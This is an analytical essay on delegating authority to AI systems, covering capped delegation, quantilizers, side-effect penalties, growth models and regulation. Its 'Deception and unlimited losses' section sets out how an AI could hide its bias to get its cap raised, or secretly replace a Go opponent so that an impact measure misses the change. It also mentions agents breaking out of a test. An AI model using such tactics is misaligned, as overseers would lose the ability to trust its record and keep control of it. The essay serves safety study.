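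Suppose the director of a laboratory lets an AI set the budget for each experiment, from nothing to $1 million. The right budget, θ, is equally likely to be any amount in that range, and only the AI knows it. The AI prefers to spend θ + b, where b is its bias toward large experiments. With a bias of 0.1, it wants to spend $100,000 too much every time. The director's loss is the square of the error, so missing by $200,000 is four times as bad as missing by $100,000.

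Among rules that don't involve chance, the director's best option for any bias b up to 1/2 is to let the AI spend any amount up to a cap of $(1 − b) million, which is $900,000 if b is 0.1. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano established this in 1991.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a condition that makes the cap easy to derive. Let t be the right budget at which the AI first reaches the cap, so the cap is t + b. Whenever the right budget is above t, the AI spends exactly the cap. The director wants that one amount to equal the average right budget in those cases, because the average minimizes squared error. The average of the amounts between t and 1 is (t + 1)/2, so

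t + b = (t + 1)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2b and a cap of 1 − b.

When the right budget is below t, the AI overspends by b and the loss is b². This happens in a share 1 − 2b of cases. In the rest, the right budget is spread evenly from b below the cap to b above it, and the average squared error is b²/3. The director's expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

With no cap the loss would be b². A director who ignored the AI and always spent $500,000 would lose 1/12 on average.

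The director might also try to reduce overspending that stays under the cap by paying out slightly less than the AI wants. The AI would then ask for more, unless larger requests made the payout uncertain. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that this uncertainty always harms the director more than the reduced overspending helps.

Their paper also covers a director who keeps the decision and treats the AI's figure as advice. An AI that wants more money will exaggerate and the director will discount what it says, so only rough information will get through. Even with a neutral go-between, the director's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3.

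| Bias, b | Cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the cap | Lowest loss with advice only | Loss without the AI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In this model, capped discretion removes about 90% of the loss that would occur without the AI when the bias is 0.1, 35% when it is 0.3 and nothing when it is 0.5. For a bias b between 0 and 0.5, the share removed is 1 − 12b² + 16b³, so the value of discretion falls smoothly to zero as disagreement grows.

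The advice column shows that at a bias of 0.1, the director loses more than three times as much by taking advice as by giving the AI a capped budget. This is surprising because advice leaves people with more control. The loss is larger because the AI shapes its advice to get the budget it wants. An adviser that reported θ truthfully, regardless of how the director would use it, would reduce the loss to zero. In this model, the designs for honest advisers by Drexler and by Bengio and colleagues are therefore worth more than any cap.

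Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that it is best for the principal to permit a single range of decisions when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. But Melumad and Shibano found that if the gap between their preferences changes steeply with the situation, the principal should sometimes allow just two decisions.

Ball and Gao add the assumption that finding out θ takes effort. An AI with a bias of 0.1 that hadn't investigated would spend $600,000. The director can ban amounts close to $600,000, which makes guessing less attractive and gives the AI a reason to investigate. Under some conditions the director prefers a slightly biased AI to an unbiased one. Without investigating, an unbiased AI would choose $500,000, as would the director, so banning that amount would hurt the director more.

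The director may also not know how likely each budget is to be the right one. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) looks for the rule that best protects the principal in the worst case. If the lowest decision the agent could want is at least as high as the highest the principal could want, the best rule ignores the agent's reports. If the two ranges overlap, the principal can let the agent have its preferred decision over part of the range without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

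### An unknown bias

In the classic model, the director knows the AI's bias. Misjudging it can make delegating worse than ignoring the AI. If the director sets a cap of $900,000 and the bias turns out to be 0.5, the expected loss is 0.142, compared with 0.083 if the director ignores the AI.

For a cap c that is at least as large as the bias, the loss is

(c − b)b² + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². A director who is unsure of the bias b should therefore set the cap so that (1 − c)² equals the expected value of b².

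If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average of b² is 0.13 and the best cap is about $640,000. This is lower than the $700,000 that would suit an AI with the average bias of 0.3, because squaring gives the larger bias more weight. The expected loss is 0.057, which is still lower than the loss from ignoring the AI, but a director who knew the AI's bias would lose only 0.046 on average.

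The director could also offer several sets of terms and see which one the AI picks. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that this doesn't help if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough. The best contract then sets the same cap for every agent.

### Delegation theory applied to AI

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to assume that people know an AI's bias. They treat delegation as a choice under uncertainty that depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what options it has (its reach).

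In one example, an AI's misalignment outweighs its better information. A box contains a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8, with equal probability. A person who always opens it gains $2 on average. Before deciding whether to open the box, an AI can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in it. If the AI shared the person's values, the person would gain $2.33 on average. But this AI is equally likely to value every outcome $4 too high or $3 too low, so it sometimes opens bad boxes and leaves good ones shut. The person's average gain falls to $1.92. The AI's extra information is worth 33 cents and its misalignment costs 42 cents, so the person should decide alone.

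The answer can reverse when an AI has options that a person lacks. In another example, the person can open any of three boxes, and the AI can open the same three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values. If each faces one of its available boxes at random, the person gains $0.67 on average and the AI $1.90, so the person would benefit from using the AI for any fee less than $1.23. This supports giving AI systems wider authority when the best options are out of people's reach. Herrmann and colleagues add that a wider range of options can also lead to much worse outcomes if the AI is misaligned, because some of the extra options may be much worse.

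The main theorem concerns handing every decision to an AI. It requires that, if people learned exactly what the AI believes and wants, they would then rank all the options as the AI does. A single disagreement breaks this condition, because some possible decision will depend on it. If people delegate only a limited set of decisions, disagreements about everything else don't matter. Narrow authority therefore needs much less alignment than broad authority, even without counting the harm that broad authority makes possible.

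The theorem assumes that people and AI systems reason with perfect consistency, but neither does. Herrmann and colleagues argue that real systems only make the problem harder. They also suggest that people could learn whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly and watching the results, but this works less well as the stakes rise.

Limiting an AI's formal authority may also leave it with more influence than intended. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. An AI that chooses which options managers see, and how to describe the trade-offs, can gain real authority even while the managers still approve every decision. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) lists recent empirical work on such questions, including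 studies of AI advice and delegation in consumer decisions, bargaining and social interactions, and one of AI help with property-tax appeals.

### Quantilizers

The laboratory's AI never misses the right budget by more than its bias unless the cap holds it back. An AI that searches through millions of plans may find one that scores very well on its stated goal and does enormous damage in some way nobody mentioned. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The page introduces an alternative by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, called a quantilizer. It works in three steps:

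1. People supply a trusted distribution of plans, for instance plans weighted by how likely a person would be to choose them.
2. The AI ranks the plans by how well it expects them to achieve the stated goal.
3. It picks one at random from the best fraction q, keeping the original weights.

With q = 100%, the AI just imitates people. As q shrinks, it gets closer to choosing the highest-scoring plan that a person might conceivably choose.

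Taylor proved a limit on the harm. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm it would do. Suppose the trusted distribution's expected harm is at most C. A lemma in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the first line of the proof:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan, because picking from the best fraction q multiplies a plan's probability by at most 1/q.

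Therefore Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) ≤ C/q.

The proof doesn't use the stated goal, so the limit holds even if the goal leaves out something vital. Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing plans gets a better score with the same guarantee.

### Ordinary work and extraordinary feats

Suppose a plan drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve, as it might for routine engineering. The table shows the average quality of the plan a quantilizer picks, in standard deviations above the average human plan.

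| Fraction, q | Average quality of the plan | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| One in a billion | 6.2 | None |

Each tenfold increase in permitted risk improves the plan less than the one before. A fairly tight cap on risk still allows most of the benefit, so loosening it gains only the remainder.

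For a pivotal act, however, the same formula gives no protection. If only one human plan in a billion would stop every rival AI project, a plan drawn from the best 1% almost certainly won't. The AI would need q to be one in a billion, which makes C/q equal to 1,000, and an upper bound above one doesn't constrain a probability. In the earlier notation, a quantilizer under a cap of h on the chance of catastrophe can use any fraction down to q = C/h, and how steeply V(h) rises depends on how rare good enough plans are among the things people do.

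The rare plan may still be safe without this guarantee, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which all the harm is concentrated among the highest-scoring plans. People would almost never write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, but they could safely accept one that a proof checker had verified. They need other evidence that a rare plan is safe, and they may not be able to get it for a pivotal act.

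A safer starting distribution would also help. If C were one in a trillion, a one-in-a-billion plan would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. But nobody could establish a figure that low by watching what people do.

*when to use quantilization* leaves open whether any realistic and potentially pivotal task would suit a quantilizer. A suitable task would have to require only a modest improvement on human performance, and people would have to express everything important either in the stated goal or in their own behaviour.

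### Limits of quantilizers

Taylor's guarantee covers one choice, and repeated choices can weaken it greatly. For example, an AI that trades shares might pick each day from the best 10% of human trades. If each day's harm is separate, the limit on harm over ten days is ten times the limit for one day. But if a crash requires a particular sequence of six trades, the AI may be ten times as likely as a person to make each one, and so a million times as likely to make all six. *explained simply quantilizers* warns that correlations between separate episodes can multiply harm in this way. If the AI instead chose a whole six-day plan from the best 10% of human plans, it would be at most ten times as likely as a person to cause the crash, but it could react less to the news.

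*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. One possible source is a language model trained only to predict human writing. *explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer by drawing N plans from such a model and keeping the best. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the N drawn, so the expected harm is at most N × C, where C is the expected harm of a single draw. Finding a one-in-a-billion plan would take around a billion draws. The model's plans may also be less safe than people's actions, since a person who writes down a reckless plan may never carry it out.

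Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulations with faulty goals. In one, Carey wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward. A program that maximized this reward learned to fall over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing programs on the true goal in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two simulations. These small tests suggest that quantilizing avoids the worst results of a bad goal, but they are weak evidence that it improves much on imitating people.

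Carey also shows why people have to know the expected harm and not just the average effect. Suppose the trusted distribution includes two equally rare plans, one that would save a million lives and one that would kill a million people. Their average effect is zero, but a quantilizer might keep the deadly plan and discard the other. If unmeasured effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

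*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that making AI optimize less would significantly reduce its performance, because the restriction applies to everything the AI plans and does. It does not consider the restriction worth that loss. It describes an alternative in which developers train an AI to pursue only short-term results and use approval to guide it beyond the short term. Taylor's own proposal for reducing the loss, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, would require low impact only within a specified domain. For example, a chemical company might let an AI propose unusual molecules but require ordinary methods for handling them.

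### Penalties on side effects

Another group of proposals lets an AI choose any plan but subtracts points for side effects. *Low impact artificial intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, proposed comparing the world with how it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. A robot would lose points for breaking a vase, for example, because it could never again reach a situation in which the vase is whole.

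Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced a third method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Developers give the AI a main goal and a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after acting and how well it could if it did nothing. The differences between these estimates measure the action's impact.

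*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this method, gives the formula:

adjusted score = main score − λ × (sum of the differences, ignoring their signs) / (a scaling factor).

A natural scaling factor is the total the AI could achieve on the extra goals if it did nothing. The weight λ sets how cautious the AI is.

For example, a laboratory robot might have to clear a bench that holds frozen samples, and the extra goals might include running tests on them. If the robot does nothing, it could score a total of 20 on the extra goals. Throwing everything away would reduce that total by 8, a scaled impact of 0.40. Moving the samples to a freezer first would reduce it by only 1, a scaled impact of 0.05, but would take longer.

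| Action | Main score | Adjusted, λ = 2 | Adjusted, λ = 10 | Adjusted, λ = 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Throw everything away | 10 | 9.2 | 6.0 | −70 |
| Save the samples, then clear the bench | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot destroys the samples when the weight is below about 6, does no work when it is above about 160, and behaves correctly in between. This range is wide because the robot can do the job carefully with little extra effort. If the only way to clear the bench were to destroy the samples, no weight would make the robot both useful and safe for the samples.

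The penalty also counts increases in what the AI could achieve. If the robot obtained keys to every laboratory and its total rose from 20 to 60, the scaled impact would be 2, five times the impact of destroying the samples. An AI that gathers power to use later therefore loses points as soon as it gains the power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds that counting changes in both directions helps remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

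### Shah's three requirements

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that any impact measure can be value-neutral, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful work. A value-neutral measure doesn't depend on what people care about. This matters because the penalty based on the measure is supposed to protect people if an AI has learned their values wrongly.

Any two of neutrality, safety and usefulness are fairly easy to achieve together. A rule against doing anything is neutral and safe, but useless. A weak penalty is neutral and allows useful work, but it won't stop every catastrophe. An AI could be safe and useful if it understood human values perfectly, but its safety would then depend on an understanding that might be faulty.

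Turner argues that catastrophes reduce people's ability to pursue many different goals, while harmless changes don't. Wiping out honeybees, for example, would make many goals harder to achieve, but wiping out smallpox would not. A measure that counted only lost species would treat the two alike. Turner's penalty improves on counting changes, but it also applies to changes that make goals easier to achieve.

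Protection is a harder case for impact penalties. Shah imagines an asteroid on course to destroy humanity. If the AI does nothing, it will be able to achieve almost no goals, so diverting the asteroid greatly changes what it can achieve and receives an enormous penalty. The same would apply to stopping somebody else's dangerous AI. An impact penalty that compares actions with doing nothing is therefore least suited to protection, the benefit that Yudkowsky argues requires the most power.

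Shah has not proved that the three requirements conflict. Turner warned against declaring the problem impossible when researchers had spent so little time on it, and pointed out that a penalty may rule out particular methods without ruling out the goal. The example of the robot with the freezer supports Turner's second point. Shah's doubt is stronger when the goal is itself a large change.

Developers can also give up neutrality for a particular job. The permission systems whose drawbacks researchers have measured on office tasks do this, because someone has to decide beforehand that the payroll is private and the price list isn't. People can make these decisions in advance for a bench or an office, but nobody knows how to do so for the whole world.

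### Deception and unlimited losses

None of these models allows for an AI that hides its aims. In the delegation model, the AI always takes the permitted decision it likes best, so its choices reveal its bias. A patient AI with a bias of 0.5 could limit its overspending to $100,000 on each of its first hundred experiments. The director would conclude that its bias was 0.1 and raise the cap from $640,000 to $900,000. If the AI then spent as it liked, the expected loss would be 0.142, and the director would have been better off without it. Anyone who widens an AI's authority because of its good record faces this problem.

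Deception also makes the numbers in the other two models unreliable. If a dishonest AI supplies the trusted distribution for a quantilizer, C could be far higher than people think. An impact penalty relies on the AI's own estimates of what it could achieve, and on what it can observe. In the debate over Turner's method, a critic described an AI with the extra goal of beating a friend at online Go. The AI secretly replaces the friend with a weak program while the screen still shows the friend's name. It can no longer beat the friend, but the measured impact is zero because a win over the program would look the same as a win over the friend. Turner accepted the example and expected to fix it, but other such gaps may be harder to find.

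Catastrophic losses are a separate problem for these models. In the laboratory example, the budget is between zero and $1 million, so squared error, measured in millions, can't exceed one and no decision is a disaster. With a quantilizer, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of human extinction meets the limit for q = 1%, even though it means about 800,000 expected deaths at today's population. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, C is infinite whenever people themselves have any chance of causing it, and the limit is then infinite for every q, whether cautious or reckless.

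An impact penalty has the opposite weakness, because the penalty for harm is finite and a large enough gain can outweigh it. With λ = 10, the robot would incur a penalty of 20 for taking the keys to every laboratory. Saving the samples is worth only 7.5, so the robot would still take the keys if they let it score more than 27.5 on its main goal. Developers can prevent this by capping the main score or locking up the keys.

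## Economic growth with AI assistants and with autonomous AI workers

Quantilizers and impact penalties restrain one AI system at a time. A government that wants to restrict AI throughout a country also needs to know how much economic growth it would give up. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research institute RAND Corporation, provides the most direct estimate. It compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI systems work on their own.

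### Tool World and Agent World

In Sytsma's Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do whole jobs at least as well as people, and firms can run as many of them as their computers allow. The two economies produce

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωM))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of AI workers. Each AI worker does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The exponent α is 0.35.

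Suppose Agent World has 100 people and 50 AI workers, and each AI worker does the work of two people. Effective labour is then 200 instead of 100, which raises output by 57% even without more buildings or machines. Firms spend part of the extra output on computers, which run more AI workers.

In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher as productive as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without AI. In Agent World, AI researchers add to the human ones, and each is as productive as 1 to 20 people. More research improves technology, though every advance makes the next one harder to find.

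Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 1,000 times, with each run covering 2025 to 2045.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World ends up with 3.55 times the output of Tool World, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. In 2% of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because the AI workers are inefficient and computers are scarce.

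The results depend most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma calls the evidence on this number highly speculative, and the range of values spans a factor of 1,000.

### The threshold at 90% of researchers

Sytsma also finds that economies gain little while AI systems are a minority of researchers. When AI systems make up less than 25% of researchers, growth is only marginally faster than in Tool World. Above 90%, growth in 2045 is much faster, but Sytsma gives the advantage as over 15 percentage points in one passage, 25 or more in another and over 30 in a third. Sytsma concludes that adopting AI researchers partially may capture only a fraction of the benefit.

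If this were right, the trade-off would look sharp. But much of the jump comes from measuring AI's role as a share of researchers. Here is what different shares mean if there are 100 human researchers and each AI researcher is as good as one person:

| AI share of researchers | Number of AI researchers | Total research effort (people alone = 1) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 |
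| 90% | 900 | 10 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99,900 | 1,000 |

Raising the AI share of workers from 10% to 50% less than doubles research effort, while raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies research effort by five. The group above 90% also has no upper limit on the ratio of AI workers to people, which reaches the thousands in some simulated economies. The gain is much smoother when measured against the number of AI workers. Sytsma estimates that 1% more AI workers adds about 0.03 percentage points to the growth advantage, or roughly two points for each doubling.

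The AI share of researchers in these runs is also an outcome of the model, not a government's choice. Economies pass 90% when AI workers are cheap to run and firms invest heavily in computers, and both conditions would speed up growth through ordinary production as well as research. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a country with 50% AI researchers would gain by raising the limit to 90%.

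### How much safety would justify Tool World

The model assumes that developers have made AI workers safe. Sytsma therefore asks how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be to offset its lower output until 2045.

The figure is 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output for a planner with very little aversion to risk, and 1.2 times for a very cautious one, who gives less weight to the few runs with extremely high growth. These are totals for the whole period, with later output discounted by 8% a year. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

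Sytsma considers the threshold relatively modest, and a comparison with what people pay to avoid death supports this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a standard American figure of $10 million for the value of a life. He calculates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, a little more than a year's output per head in the United States. On that basis, Tool World would be the better choice if Agent World added more than about 1 to 2.5 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. This figure is rough because it combines two models, but many people who work on AI safety put the risk well above it.

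Sytsma also estimates that if AI workers became able to replicate themselves one year earlier, the typical gain would be worth about 60% of a year's output. By the same measure, delaying Agent World by a year for safety work would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

### Replacing workers and granting authority

The gap between the two worlds is weak evidence of how much authority AI systems need, because the model measures how much human labour they replace. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI invoice clerks, each of which can only read one supplier's account and approve payments of up to $500. All of them would count as Agent World workers despite their very narrow permissions. An economy of Drexler's bounded services could, in principle, get most of Agent World's growth.

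Human supervision doesn't have to return the economy to Tool World either. If every 100 hours of AI work needed one hour of human attention, and a tenth of the workforce provided it, there could be ten AI workers for each human worker. If each did as much as a person, Sytsma's production function would give more than four times the original output, even without any new buildings or machines. These numbers are invented. Output would again depend on population once every supervisor was busy, but the limit would be far above the one Sytsma sets for Tool World.

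Tool World's growth is low partly because, in the model, AI tools raise output only by helping researchers improve technology. A tool that helps an accountant work faster adds nothing directly. Sytsma cites evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in various occupations. If the whole workforce gained that much, a generous assumption, output would rise by about 9% to 36% even with the same machines. The model projects a gain of only 3% for Tool World by 2045.

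The cap on how much tools can help researchers matters even more. If tools can make a researcher at most 1.9 times as productive, then by Amdahl's law the researcher must still do at least 53% of the original work. Claude's translation of the Bun program suggests that this cap is far too low for at least some tasks. If an assistant made each person ten times as productive, the research equation would give the same progress as adding nine AI researchers for every human one. Much of the difference in research between the two worlds therefore comes from the cap, which Sytsma assumed.

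### Weak links

Sytsma may also overstate the growth in Agent World. The model treats people and AI workers as perfect substitutes, so more AI workers can always make up for a shortage of people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume instead that production needs many different tasks and that the slowest ones, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. For example, a builder who gets architectural drawings instantly still has to wait for the bricklayers.

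Suppose AI could do, in unlimited quantities, the tasks that now make up a share s of the economy's costs. Output would become

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times as large. The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 19%. That second figure depends heavily on σ. It would be 50% if σ were 0.5 and 238% if σ were 0.75.

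With σ at 0.3, the gains come mostly from the last tasks to be automated:

| Share of the economy that AI does without limit | Output (today = 1) |
|---:|---:|
| One third | 1.2 |
| One half | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 7.2 |
| 100% | No limit |

The first column shows how much of the economy's work AI does, and many narrow systems could share that work, so the trade-off is less sharp than it looks. The curve is a stronger argument against making a person approve every job, because approval then becomes a weak link itself. Setting permissions in advance mostly avoids this problem.

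There is some historical evidence that productivity growth depends on automation spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. The estimate is rough, partly because it relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated each year.

They also simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues at its historical pace, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. For this case, Jones's May 2026 slides show growth reaching 13% in 2040.

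Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which AI eventually does everything and one in which people always do 3% of tasks. At the historical pace, the two look the same for about 75 years. At the faster pace, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but the contrast still suggests that a rule keeping a few decisions for people would barely reduce income for decades at the historical pace, and could reduce it greatly within a generation at the faster pace.

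Critics of the weak-links model expect automation to arrive sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak-link bottlenecks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18% every year. Leading economists' estimates differ too widely for a decision about AI's authority to rely heavily on any single growth figure.

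Weak links may also mean that a country has to accept much of the danger from AI years before it sees most of the growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that large gains require strengthening nearly every link in a chain, while an attacker only has to break one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to total output, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

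### Growth against the risk of extinction

In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance each year that humanity dies out. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals

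growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10.

In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Accepted chance of extinction |
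|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ = 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, they would stop using the AI after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, below the threshold of six, and nobody should use the AI at all.

Jones finds that even infinite consumption doesn't change the cautious results much, because when γ is 2 or more, wealth can improve a life only so much. The main exception is AI that helps people live longer. Longer lives directly offset the risk of death, so people may accept considerable danger to get them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) similarly suggests that better health could matter more than growth. But the health benefits favour dangerous AI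 only if safer systems can't find the cures, and the medical examples so far suggest that AI can achieve a lot with narrow authority.

Jones's model has only one kind of AI, whose growth and risk come together, so it doesn't compare bounded systems with powerful ones. Suppose we add bounded systems that raise consumption by 4% a year with a yearly extinction risk of 0.2%, a growth-to-risk ratio of 20. With γ = 2, people would use them for about 27 years and become three times as rich, at a total risk of about 5%. With Jones's faster AI, they would stop at 1.57 times today's consumption, after accepting a 4% risk. The slower systems do better because they produce more growth for each unit of risk. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since Jones's simple model doesn't account for the years people spend waiting to get rich.

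### Gradual adoption

A government can also widen AI's use slowly and learn from the results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. In their model, some industries that have adopted it can't go back to their old methods if a disaster strikes.

Waiting has value because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should first adopt the technology in industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up adoption only once it is fairly sure that the technology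 is safe.

Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. In one model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible losses grow along with the benefits. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Sytsma's high growth figures for Agent World are therefore not, by themselves, a reason to hurry adoption.

The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Some dangers of AI may appear only after wide use or once systems are much more capable, in which case a decade without incidents would be weaker evidence of safety. A deceptive AI could also deliberately avoid causing incidents for years.

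Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt the technology too quickly, because the firms bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct this. If those aren't practical, a government can forbid the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes fail when a regulator can't see how dangerous developers expect their systems to be. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether to release a system or test it in isolation, then approve or withdraw it based on what the regulator has learned.

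### Tool AI and AI as normal technology

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, want governments to allow powerful tools and prevent uncontrollable agents. According to Sytsma, Tegmark believes controllable tool AI can bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of AGI.

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts how proteins fold is intelligent but narrow, and a driverless car is autonomous but can do only one job, so neither worries Aguirre much. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Governments would also cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations,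 a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Sytsma's figures weaken this position less than they seem to, because Aguirre's rules would permit many systems that count as Agent World workers, such as the invoice clerks, which are autonomous but not general. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, because users can easily turn a general adviser into an agent. A government would have to monitor how people use the permitted tools as well as how developers build them.

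In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising it. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They doubt that AI calls for drastic measures such as restricting who can develop it, and would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse.

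Their forecast of slow adoption fits Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, in which reserving some work for people costs little for decades. Their view of power depends on AI systems staying within the control people grant them, which the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not do. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives little protection against an agent that breaks out of a test.

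### Competition

Other writers think competition will give AI more authority whatever the public prefers. Gwern, for example, argues that agents earn more than tools. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will displace those that hold back.

Competition can push firms to drop human review of AI work even when the public gains little from it. Suppose two firms charge $100 for the same job, and $5 of that pays a person to review the AI's work. A firm that drops the review can charge $96 and take most of the customers. The public saves at most $5 a job and loses whatever protection the review provided. The second firm then drops its review because it could not survive at the higher price, so its decision doesn't show that the job needed an unsupervised AI.

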